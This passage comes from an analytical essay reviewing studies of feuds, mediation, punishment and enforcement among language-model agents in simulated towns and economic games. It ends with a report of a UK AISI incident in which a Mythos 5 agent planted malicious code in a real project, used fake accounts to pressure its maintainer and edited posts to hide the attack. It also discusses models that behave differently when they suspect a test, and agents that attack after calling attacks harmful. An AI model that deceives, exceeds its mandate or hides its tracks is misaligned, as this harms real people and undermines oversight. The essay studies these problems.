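Part of the problem was that the models other than Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, before any agent had a track record. In later rounds, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. These punishments then counted against the agents that carried them out, as can also happen with public gossip, so one conflict could spread from partner to partner.

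Agents cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Timing may explain some of this difference, since partners without a history appear only in the first round, before any agent has had a bad experience.

The detailed version scored lower than the simple one, even though it let an agent see when its partner had defected only against a known defector. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way they wrote it out, did more harm than good. The detailed records are hard to follow because each partner's history is nested inside another's.

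Two further results suggest that agents weren't calculating carefully. In the prisoner's dilemma, both versions of reputation worked better when agents saw two past rounds instead of three (though four rounds were no worse than three). Both also worked better when the chance of another round fell from 80% to 70%. Fewer expected rounds should weaken the threat of a bad reputation, so agents that understood the threat should have cooperated less.

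Reputation did work fairly well in the trust game, where most agents hesitated only slightly in the first round. This fits the idea that reputation worked less well elsewhere largely because of a bad start.

### Letting the better models take over

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. Each model started with an equal share of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more gained share from the rest. Only their shares of the population changed, since no agent learned between steps.

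| Mechanism | Equal mixture | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

(The calculation doesn't work for reputation, because earnings there depend on more than who is playing whom.)

Selection removed what little cooperation there was when the models had no mechanism to support it. Adding a mechanism made cooperation profitable, so the models that reliably cooperated took over. High earnings in the original mixture did not always last. In one public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B started as the second-best earner and ended as the second-worst.

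This is encouraging for repetition in particular, which needs no outside enforcement. But the calculation reached almost full cooperation by replacing the agents that caused trouble, not by changing how they behaved. An operator could likewise replace a violent agent in a simulated town, but that would remove the agent rather than settle its quarrels. The calculation also included only six general-purpose models. An agent trained to exploit these mechanisms might do better against them, and Tewolde and colleagues leave that test to future work.

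### What the proof leaves out

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among purely selfish players, although the strongest form of the result requires the detailed version of reputation. The proof for repetition uses grim trigger, a strategy that never cooperates again after a defection. In their prisoner's dilemma, defecting against it gains 1 point now and loses 1 point in every later round. With an 80% chance of another round each time, four more rounds follow on average, so defecting loses more than it gains.

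The proof assumes that nobody makes mistakes. If two grim-trigger players each erred in 1% of their moves, the first mistake would come after about 50 rounds on average, and they would then defect for the rest of the game. The reputation proof uses a rule that is fairer to punishers, because refusing to help a known offender doesn't damage an agent's standing. But an agent that defects once against a partner in good standing, even by accident, stays "bad" forever.

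In the proofs for mediation and contracts, if an agent refuses to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract, everyone defects in that game, with no punishment in later games. A mistake should therefore do less harm than it would under permanent punishment, because it disrupts cooperation in one game instead of all the later ones.

We can learn little about feuds from the tests of mediation and contracts, because the agents met only once and had nothing to resent. An agent that had just been robbed might reject any mediator the thief proposed, even a good one. The proof shows that cooperation can last once agents expect it. But universal defection also remains stable under all four mechanisms, and the proof doesn't show how a group that expects defection can start cooperating.

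### An AI conciliator in an angry dispute

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested mediators on people who were already arguing. They used the same dispute over a basketball jersey that Rakshit and colleagues studied. The buyer and seller have each posted a bad review of the other before they start to chat, so there is already some retaliation to undo.

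In this version, 164 people played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. An AI conciliator joined 55 of the disputes, an untrained person recruited online joined 50, and the other 59 had no conciliator. When the conciliator was an AI, a small model rated the need for help after each message, and a larger model, GPT-5, wrote to both parties if the rating was above seven out of ten. Human and AI conciliators could both see how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology.

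Another model rated the emotions in the sellers' messages on a scale from 0 to 1. With the AI conciliator, negative emotion fell from 0.24 just before an intervention to 0.18 just after it. It didn't fall significantly with the human conciliators. People often calm down after an outburst anyway, so Hale and Gratch had the AI conciliator mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have intervened. Negative emotion didn't fall significantly there either, so the AI's messages probably had an effect.

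The model's emotion ratings are the weak point. The measure of negative emotion combined its ratings of anger, fear and sadness. Its anger ratings agreed moderately well with those of human readers (a correlation of 0.58), but its fear ratings were almost unrelated to theirs (0.03).

The evidence that calmer messages led to better outcomes is weaker. Sellers or buyers walked away from 47% of disputes with the AI conciliator, 58% with a human one and 54% with none. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and reliably detecting an 11-point gap would take more than 300 disputes in each condition. When the two sides cared about different things, and so had something to trade, disputes with the AI seemed to produce more total value than those with a human. That result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and the comparison left out the disputes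 with no conciliator.

If the AI did produce better deals, its suggestions may be the reason. It proposed a trade at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human conciliators. In one message, it offered the parties a choice between two complete deals, one of which was a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping. A human conciliator gave the less helpful advice that both parties would have to compromise.

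Trained mediators might have done much better than these novices. The experiment also calmed people who were arguing with a language model agent, and agents may not respond as people do. The dispute ended with the chat, so no one could take revenge the next day.

### Conciliators between simulated parties

Two other studies used language model agents for all the parties. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) built a system called AgentMediation and ran more than 14,000 simulated mediations based on 330 real civil disputes from China. The parties stated their positions, the mediator proposed a solution, and bargaining lasted up to five rounds. A mediation succeeded only if every party accepted the final proposal.

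With no special instructions, 82% succeeded. When the researchers told one randomly chosen party to compete, which meant putting its own interests first and giving little weight to the other side's, success fell to 29%. When all parties competed, it fell to 11%. Success was 37% when every party was told to avoid conflict and 99% when all parties looked for a compromise. A drop is unsurprising when agents are told to compete, but a single competing party caused most of it. Delegated mediation is also vulnerable to a single party, since one refusal makes it fail.

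Chen and colleagues also rewrote the disputes to emphasise different causes. Mediation succeeded in 68% of cases when the cause was an outside event such as a natural disaster, 47% when it was competition over resources, and 36% when it was misconduct such as deception. Mediation may therefore work less well in feuds, which usually involve an accusation of wrongdoing.

When all parties were told to accommodate the others, 97% of mediations succeeded, but the parties were slightly less satisfied than under the default instructions. Some may have accepted a deal they resented. The main results include no disputes without a mediator, so even the 82% doesn't measure how much the mediator contributed.

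*PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) included that comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 played all the parties in six cases from Harvard's negotiation training materials. GPT-4.1 played either a generic mediator or a "socially intelligent" one, which looked for emotional, reasoning and communication problems before choosing what to say. The table shows how much agreement rose during the negotiation, in percentage points. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations.

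| Parties' style | No mediator | Generic mediator | Socially intelligent mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding conflict | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The socially intelligent mediator added almost 4 points over having no mediator, both when the parties competed and when they accommodated each other. The gain was proportionally larger for competing parties, who moved much less towards agreement without help. This mediator made no difference when the parties had no set style, and both mediators did worse than none when the parties avoided conflict. Avoiding parties put off contentious topics and settled the easy ones first, so an eager mediator may have interrupted an approach that was already working. A town might therefore do better with a conciliator that steps in only when a quarrel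 is getting worse.

These effects are modest, and GPT-4.1 also judged how much the parties agreed, which could have favoured mediators that ran on the same model. The judge's ratings of how intelligent an intervention was had almost no correlation (0.01) with whether agreement improved over the next five turns. Liu and colleagues argue that good mediation sometimes has to bring hidden disagreements into the open before it can resolve them. That is plausible, but it is also possible that the judge rewarded messages that sounded wise but didn't help.

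### A feud already under way

The more important question for a simulated town is whether a peacemaker can end a conflict between agents that have already hurt each other and will meet again the next day. Emergence World doesn't answer it, because its "conflict mediator", Anchor, was told to provoke conflict and treat complacency as the enemy. When Anchor punched Blackbox back in the Grok world, it shouted about punching "the complacency out", so even its retaliation may have come partly from its instructions. In the mixed world, Anchor set two fires. In the Claude world, it proposed a rule that public research claims must be testable, and the town passed it on the first day. These results show how different models interpret an order to provoke conflict.

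To test this properly, researchers could save the state of a town just after two agents begin to retaliate, then continue it in several copies. They would add a conciliator to one copy and an ordinary resident to another, to check whether any newcomer would change the quarrel. In a third, the two agents could sign a contract that the program enforces, for example by returning stolen credits automatically. The researchers would then count how often the original pair, and anyone who had joined in, attacked each other over the following week. They would need many copies of each kind because runs of these towns vary so much.

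Such a test should include an aggressor that doesn't want peace. In the mixed world, Kade would have had good reason to sign an agreement against arson, but Flora, the arsonist, would have had no obvious reason to. Conciliators and contracts both need the consent of the agent causing the harm. If it refuses, its neighbours have to put up with the attacks or find a way to leave the attacker worse off for making them.

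## Does punishment restrain agents or provoke them?

Punishing an attacker harms it, and it may retaliate as it might against any other harm. When Kade stole from Flora in response to the fires, Flora kept burning buildings. But the threat of punishment alone can prevent an attack if the would-be attacker expects to lose more than it gains. Economists have long studied both effects in people, and researchers have recently run the same experiments on language models.

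### Paying to fine a free rider

In the public goods game that Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter used in 2008, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token a player puts in a shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps all 20 tokens while the other three contribute everything ends with 44. Without punishment, people tend to contribute about half their tokens at first and less as the game goes on.

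Punishment adds a second stage, in which players see what the others contributed and can pay to fine them. Each token spent takes 3 tokens from the target. If the three contributors each spend 2 tokens on fining the free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens and ends with 26, less than it would have earned by contributing. But fining is also a social dilemma, because each contributor would save 2 tokens by leaving it to the others. If one of them does, the total fine falls to 12 tokens, and free riding earns exactly as much as contributing.

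People will pay to fine others, and they usually contribute more when fines are possible. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, puts the difference in last-round contributions at about 12 of the 20 tokens.

Punishment can also backfire. Herrmann and colleagues ran the game in many societies, and in some of them players often fined the highest contributors. One likely motive is revenge, since free riders who have been fined may suspect the high contributors of fining them. Nikos Nikiforakis tested revenge in 2008 by adding a third stage, in which players could fine those who had just fined them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. If two players each spend 2 tokens a round on fining the other, each loses 8 tokens a round, which is two-thirds of what full cooperation would earn them.

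### Models that would rather reward

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to put in that group's pot. Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to spend on rewarding or fining each other. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on a fine took away 3.

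The human figures in the table come from an earlier experiment with the same design.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Fines per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
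| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The four models without special training in reasoning contributed 69% to 94% of their tokens, while the reasoning models contributed 27% to 63%. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. In one explanation that supports their conclusion, o1-mini wrote that it would earn the most by contributing nothing, because the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation.

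But the three o3-mini rows show the opposite, since the model contributed more at each higher reasoning setting. The high setting had only one run, as did o1-preview, so this trend is also uncertain. All nine versions are now old, and the contrast may come more from how OpenAI trained its early reasoning models than from reasoning itself.

Punishment explains little of the cooperation. GPT-4o's agents almost never fined anyone, and every model preferred rewards to fines, whereas people imposed more fines than rewards. The threat of a fine, which can work even if nobody is fined, doesn't seem to have been decisive either. GPT-4o mini spent two-fifths of its rounds in the group without sanctions and still contributed more than GPT-4o, while o3-mini at the medium setting always chose the group with sanctions and contributed only 11 tokens.

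The preference for rewards may also be sensible. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, while a fine destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target. The researchers reshuffled the agents' labels every round, so a fined agent had no way to find its punisher again, and we can't tell whether fines would otherwise have started feuds.

### Fines that hit the wrong agents

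Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models that Alibaba released in 2024. He kept the same four players together for all ten rounds, as Herrmann and colleagues had. Punishment didn't raise final contributions at any model size.

The last two columns of the table show how the punishment an agent received varied with its contribution. A positive number means agents who contributed more received more punishment.

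| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without fines | Final contribution with fines | Targeting, all rounds | Targeting, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 | 1.04 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 | −0.30 |

Three of the six models mostly fined the agents who contributed the most. That could have taught those agents to give less, but it can't fully explain the fall in contributions, because the 3-billion-parameter model had the largest fall and no such bias. Teo also renamed the fine "deduction", "fee" or "points", and no name consistently did better than the others.

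To measure retaliation, Teo compared the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it handed out in the next. The correlation ranged from −0.13 to +0.12, so agents who had just paid fines were about as likely to punish as anyone else. Teo also doubts that revenge was the motive because agents were already fining high contributors in round 1, when there was nothing to avenge. This was true of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion model fined low contributors in round 1 and began fining high contributors only later.

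The design gave agents little chance to take revenge. Agents were told in their prompt that their targets wouldn't know who had punished them. The published version of that prompt also lists only the current round's contributions, not earlier fines. If agents saw the same prompt in later rounds, they might not have known they had been fined when they chose whom to fine, and we would expect a correlation near zero however strongly the model tended to retaliate. The program also counted answers it couldn't read as fines of zero, which would tend to hide a weak correlation.

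The study is a single author's working draft that tested small, older models. It is decent evidence that giving agents the power to fine doesn't automatically produce cooperation, but much weaker evidence that agents don't retaliate.

### Agents told to punish

Fines do restrain free riders in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, but that experiment assigned the punishers their role. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight agents running on Llama 3 70B share restaurant bills. Ordering the expensive meal was defection, because the others at the table paid for part of it. The researchers gave each agent one of four strategies:

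- Easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and never punish.
- Cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and punish defectors.
- Moralists do the same, but also punish anyone who fails to punish.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, then cooperate from then on.

Moralists are an answer to the dilemma of who pays for fines, because leaving the job to others now brings a fine too.

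After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of another agent picked at random, and copied that agent's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the other agent's lead. If the other agent was 2 points ahead, the chance of copying it was 88%.

When the prompts didn't say how much a punishment cost, reluctant cooperators took over. When a punishment cost the target three or six times as much as the punisher, reluctant cooperators died out, leaving moralists and cooperator-punishers. This matches a well-known mathematical model by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, but the language model had little influence on the result because it followed its assigned strategies perfectly and a formula determined which ones spread. The experiment also had only six runs of ten meals each. More importantly, none of the four strategies involves punishing in return, so fines could only restrain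 agents, not provoke them.

### From robbery to a ruler

Agents that write their own rules seem to prefer leaving punishment to an authority. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports 30 runs in which agents discussed what rules their group should have. The agents proposed many penalties, but always for the software or an overseer to apply. They never proposed that agents should give up some of their own resources to punish each other.

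The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes made the classic case for such an authority in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that people without a common power to fear live in a war of all against all, and that they escape it by submitting to a ruler who keeps the peace. In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether nine agents running on GPT-3.5 would follow the same path. Each agent started with 10 units of land and 2 of food, ate 1 unit of food a day, and could farm, trade, rob or donate once a day.

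An agent facing a robber could fight or concede. If it conceded, the robber became its superior for good, free to take its food and land but expected to protect it from others. In all four baseline runs, every agent ended up under a single ruler, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, behaviour changed sharply once a ruler had emerged:

| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
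|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39% | 4% |
| Robbery that the victim resisted | 31% | 1% |
| Farming | 48% | 74% |
| Trade | 13% | 23% |

The study's design caused much of what happened, starting with the violence. The prompts told agents that they were self-centred, that ethics didn't restrain them and that glory mattered more than survival. An agent with less than 1 unit of food had orders to rob. Agents hardly needed to rob to eat, because a day's farming on 10 units of land yielded an average of 5 units of food, enough for five days.

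The rules also pushed the agents towards a single ruler. An agent couldn't take back its submission, and its own subordinates went with it to the new superior. The number of independent agents could therefore only fall, and eight submissions were enough to leave one ruler. After that, much of the peace was compulsory, because subordinates couldn't refuse their superior or act against it. This also meant that a robbery by the ruler could never count as resisted. Agents were told in the prompt that the superior would punish outside robbers, but they had no separate action for punishing anyone.

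The agents did decide when to give in, and that decision depended heavily on memory. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When they remembered very little, a single ruler took more than 90 days to emerge on average, and some groups never produced one. Forgetting therefore prolonged the fighting, whereas in repeated games a shorter memory has often helped to end conflict. Part of the reason is that the agents were prompted to concede only after losing to the same opponent many times, and they couldn't count defeats they had forgotten.

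The outcome also depended on how random the model's answers were. When Dai and colleagues restricted GPT-3.5 to its more likely responses, agents did nothing but rob and resist. The result is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is an early model, and no one seems to have directly replicated it with newer ones.

### A manager with the power to fine

Later work gave better models a milder form of authority. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) put five agents in a public goods game and made one of them manager. Only the manager saw what each agent had contributed. It could spend up to 10 tokens on fines and 10 on rewards, and each token spent took three from a worker or gave them three. Workers couldn't fine the manager back, but in some versions they could vote it out.

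With a manager, Grok 3's cooperation (contributing anything at all) rose from 16% to 100%. Seyedin and colleagues credit enforcement, but the groups with managers could also talk, and talk without a manager raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen Plus kept breaking promises, and its cooperation rose from zero to 56–76% with a manager, about the same as the 62% it reached through talk alone.

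Comparing mixed groups is fairer, because they could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, cooperation was 99–100% in all six combinations of models. Without one, it was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five combinations that included Qwen and nearly the same in the sixth. So a manager probably helps when a group contains a persistent free rider, though four Claude agents kept one Qwen agent cooperating without a manager.

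Even this result needs some caution, because the study's numbers vary a lot. In two sets of runs with neither talk nor a manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rates were 96% and 55.5%, although the conditions appear to have been identical.

Central power also gave agents something new to compete for. When the manager's job came with a salary, five of the six models made private deals to win or keep it. In single-model groups, agents never replaced their first manager in 27 elections. A bad manager might therefore have stayed in office, leaving workers little recourse against it.

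### Making the harmful act impossible

Fines and rulers both discourage harmful acts but leave them possible. The alternative is to have the software block them. In Emergence World, the rules forbade arson but the arson tool still worked. Akkil and colleagues argue that a written rule can fail under pressure because it relies on the model to obey. They propose checks that run between an agent's decision and its effect. If a required condition isn't met, the check blocks the action, no matter how the agent justifies it.

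The town already had simple checks of this kind, such as letting agents vote only at the town hall. A stricter check might require the owner's signed permission before any credits leave an account, which would prevent theft but still allow gifts.

Deterrence works only if the agent expects to be caught, understands the penalty and isn't willing to accept it. Someone must also carry out the punishment when the threat fails, and the target may retaliate. Prevention avoids both problems because, in Richardson's terms, agents can't use an act that the software blocks as a first offence or as a reply. If the software had stopped agents from burning buildings, for example, Kade would have had no fires to avenge.

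*AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of AI agents, connects automatic enforcement to Hobbes, who wrote that agreements without the sword are only words. It calls enforcement by program code "the sword without the sovereign". But some contracts between agents also use code to impose fines, and an automatic fine is still a form of deterrence. It does, however, leave the target with no punisher to attack.

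*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) comes closest to testing prevention. In its simulated market, 18 agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered goods for 200 rounds while the researchers added up to 16 troublemakers. An agent could cheat by taking a partner's goods without handing over its own. Of eight arrangements, the best was a mediator that could carry out a trade for both sides, so that neither could cheat. It did better than letting agents punish cheats at their own expense or having a central authority issue penalties. But using the mediator was optional, so it couldn't block every dishonest trade.

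Akkil and colleagues haven't reported on a town where arson or theft is disabled. Agents in such a town might turn to other hostile acts, especially if they still needed to dominate others to gain influence. Several kinds of harm would also remain possible, because agents can cause them with the same actions they use in ordinary social life.

A developer could remove the town's special tool for intimidating others, for example, but an agent could still put the same threat in an ordinary message. Lies are even harder to block. The Claude world had no punches, thefts or fires, yet it had the most confirmed lies about credits. To block lies, the software would have to judge what agents say, which the study's classifier did unreliably. It flagged 28 statements in the mixed world as deceptive. When the researchers checked them against the town's records, 12 were deceptive, seven weren't, and nine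 were impossible to verify. Some of the wrongly flagged statements, there and in the Gemini world, were true reports of theft or arson, so a filter that blocked everything the classifier flagged would have blocked some victims' reports.

Exclusion is hard to prevent for a different reason. Software can stop an agent from acting, but it can't easily make one agent trade with another or support it. Agents in the town earned credits through their neighbours' votes, so a group could deprive a member of credits by never voting for it, without doing anything forbidden that a check could block. A developer could at least take away the agents' power to remove one another by vote, but agents in the mixed world also used that power to remove Mira, one of the two most violent agents.

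## How much do the simulations say about agents at work in the world?

Agents in the simulated towns had a tool for burning down buildings, which a company won't give to agents that share code or a budget. Whether the simulations help predict how the company's agents will behave depends on why the simulated agents fought, and some of the possible reasons have little to do with ordinary work.

### A tool that mentions revenge

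In Emergence World, an agent choosing its next action saw a short description of each available tool. Akkil and colleagues write that they included the three criminal tools to create moral dilemmas. The arson tool's description called arson an extreme criminal act and included the instruction to "use it only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This instruction discourages arson, but it also lists revenge as an acceptable motive, and researchers studying feuds would want revenge to arise without a hint. The word "character" also suggests that the agent is playing a part in a story.

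The descriptions of punching and stealing call both acts illegal and mention no motive. The mixed world's breakdown by agent lists 158 punches and threats and 24 thefts, compared with 55 fires (or 83, if Flora lit 56 rather than 28). The arson wording therefore can't directly account for most of the offences. But the general instructions pushed agents the same way. An agent deciding whether to let an insult pass had just read, under a heading about a bias toward action, that empty talk and passive observation would lose it energy and influence.

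The main reply is that the Claude agents read the same descriptions and never used any of the three tools, so the wording alone wasn't enough to cause crime. It may still have had a large effect on Gemini, since some models may be more easily influenced by hints than others.

To find out, researchers could rerun the Gemini town with a description of only what the fire-setting tool does. If fires became rare while punches continued as before, the original wording probably caused the fires. Fires could also become more common, because the neutral description would drop the warning as well as the list of motives. A third version, with the warning but no motives, would separate the two effects. The neutral version would also be the closest to real work, where the description of a tool for deleting files is unlikely to list motives such as revenge.

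### Playing a part, or suspecting a test

The prompts in Emergence World revealed that the setting was artificial by telling each agent that it lived in "an agent civilization". An agent may behave worse in a simulation than it would at work if it assumes nobody real can get hurt, or better if it assumes somebody is grading its conduct. A simulation could therefore overstate or understate hostility.

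The newest models very often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

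A model can consider whether it is being tested without acting on the thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining its models' internal activity during behavioural tests. Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the awareness changed behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, we can't correct a simulation's results for the effect of this awareness.

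Akkil and colleagues don't report how often their own, cheaper agents suspected a test. If those agents did suspect one and behaved better because of it, the violence in the Grok and Gemini worlds is even more striking. Suspicion casts more doubt on the peaceful results, such as the Claude world's clean record. GPT-4o attacked its hungry neighbour less often when the prompt said it was in a game, which is a little evidence against the idea that agents fight because they think it's only a game.

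Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are in real use.

### Models change faster than the experiments

Akkil and colleagues accept that the companies' flagship models might have behaved differently from the cheaper ones in Emergence World. The Grok world ran on a "non-reasoning" version of Grok 4.1 Fast, which answers without first working through the problem. That world's collapse is therefore weak evidence about the reasoning version of the same model, and even weaker evidence about its successors. It isn't obvious which version would be more peaceful, since in experiments by Liu and colleagues, asking for written reasoning lowered cooperation more often than it raised it.

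In the list for the mixed world, the model's name is just "grok-4-1-fast". This is probably an abbreviation, because Gemini's name is shortened there too. But if those three agents reasoned before acting, that could also help explain why they offended so much less than the agents in the Grok world.

Newer models don't reliably escalate less than older ones, though. The three models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises were much newer than the ones Rivera and colleagues tested, yet at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in almost every game. Results from cheap models are also relevant, because a company that wants to run many agents for weeks has the same reason to choose them as the researchers had.

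Some findings should also last longer than others. The exact rate at which a model punches its neighbours may be out of date within months. But an agent can hold a grudge only if some trace of the offence reaches its prompt, and that will stay true until developers build agents differently.

### Angrier than people, and more alike

Agents may also not quarrel as people do. Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, compared the two using the dispute over a basketball jersey that Rakshit and colleagues also studied. They took 248 conversations between human volunteers and generated 250 between two copies of each of four models. They gave the models a mix of personalities and priorities that roughly matched the volunteers'.

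The table shows how far each model was from the human conversations on four measures. Lower numbers mean a closer match, and the columns use different scales.

| Model | Adapting to the other's wording | Course of anger | Amount of anger | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.004 | 0.195 | 0.183 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.011 | 0.465 | 0.186 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.014 | 0.345 | 0.212 | 0.102 |
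| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.007 | 0.363 | 0.367 | 0.018 |

The course of anger is how it rises and falls during the conversation, and the amount of anger is the area under that curve. Strategy is the mix of appeals to each side's interests, to rights and rules, and to power, including threats.

GPT-4.1 came closest on both measures of anger and on adapting to the other speaker, while Claude was by far the closest on strategy. Kwon and colleagues also compared vocabulary, and no model was clearly best. Gemini was closest on words linked to negotiating strategy, and GPT-4.1 and Claude tied for closest on words linked to the dispute in general.

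All four models sounded angrier than people. The human average anger score was 0.286, while GPT-4.1 scored about 0.47 and Claude about 0.65. The models also tended to talk for longer than people, which might explain part of the gap if the measure doesn't adjust for length. Conversation length can't explain why Claude scored highest of the four, because Claude had the shortest conversations.

Claude sounded the angriest of the four models but almost never walked away without a deal, while Gemini walked away from 53% of its disputes. Among people arguing about the same jersey, the most frustrated were the most likely to end without agreement, so an observer used to human quarrels could easily misjudge which pair of agents was less likely to reach a deal. This comparison covers only four models, and anger might still predict a breakdown within a single model.

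Anger also varied less from one pair of agents to the next than it did among people. Feuds between people may often start with the few who lose their temper. In a town of ten agents running on one model, either none or all of them might be quick to anger, which could be one reason the single-model towns ended so differently.

These differences are serious, but they are mainly a reason not to use agents to predict how people will fight. Agents can be a good guide to other agents without resembling people. The resemblance matters more when one side of the conflict is human, or when someone proposes to calm agents with a remedy that has only worked on people. The human baseline is also imperfect, because the volunteers were playing roles and had not actually bought a jersey.

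### The agent and the maintainer

In July 2026, an agent that AISI was testing tried to trick real people into accepting malicious code. The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, according to its *Incident Report*. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, a figure that also appears in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The tenth was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

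In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted code with a hidden attack to a public software project unrelated to the exercise. It created several fake accounts and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving through an anonymity network and stopped every run within an hour. The team found no evidence of real-world harm.

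Only the agent was hostile; the maintainer just said no. The agent's conduct got worse as it met resistance, which resembles escalation, but AISI attributes that conduct to the agent's persistence in trying to finish the task. In Richardson's terms, this is closer to a constant grievance than to a reaction to the other side's hostility.

The conditions were also unusual. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and missing filters. In some runs, AISI had worded the task wrongly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the exercise. AISI also hadn't told agents to avoid deceiving people. But agents misbehaved in some correctly worded runs as well. The incident is good evidence that a current model can attack a stranger without being given a role that calls for conflict, but it is much weaker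 evidence of how often this would happen with the usual safeguards on.

### Did it know the people were real?

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that the website hosting the project was "genuinely real". The agent still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. If it attacked them because it believed they were, the same model might not harm people it knew to be real.

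Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested this by replaying the incident with simulated websites. They stopped the transcript just before the attack and edited the summary the model used to remember its earlier work. Each edit added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet it went on to attack in every observed sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

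So the attack doesn't seem to have depended on the belief that the maintainer was fictional. This isn't quite conclusive, because the replays were also simulations, and the model may have assumed one thing while working and said another when questioned. Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would hurt real people.

The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected an alignment test more often. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. They recommend treating misconduct as important evidence of a fault even if the model says it thinks its surroundings are simulated. That seems right, though good conduct by a model that suspects a test deserves less weight.

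The gap between what agents say and what they do also matters for peacemaking. A conciliator might get two agents to agree that burning houses is wrong, but one or both might burn a house the next day.

### One agent against one person

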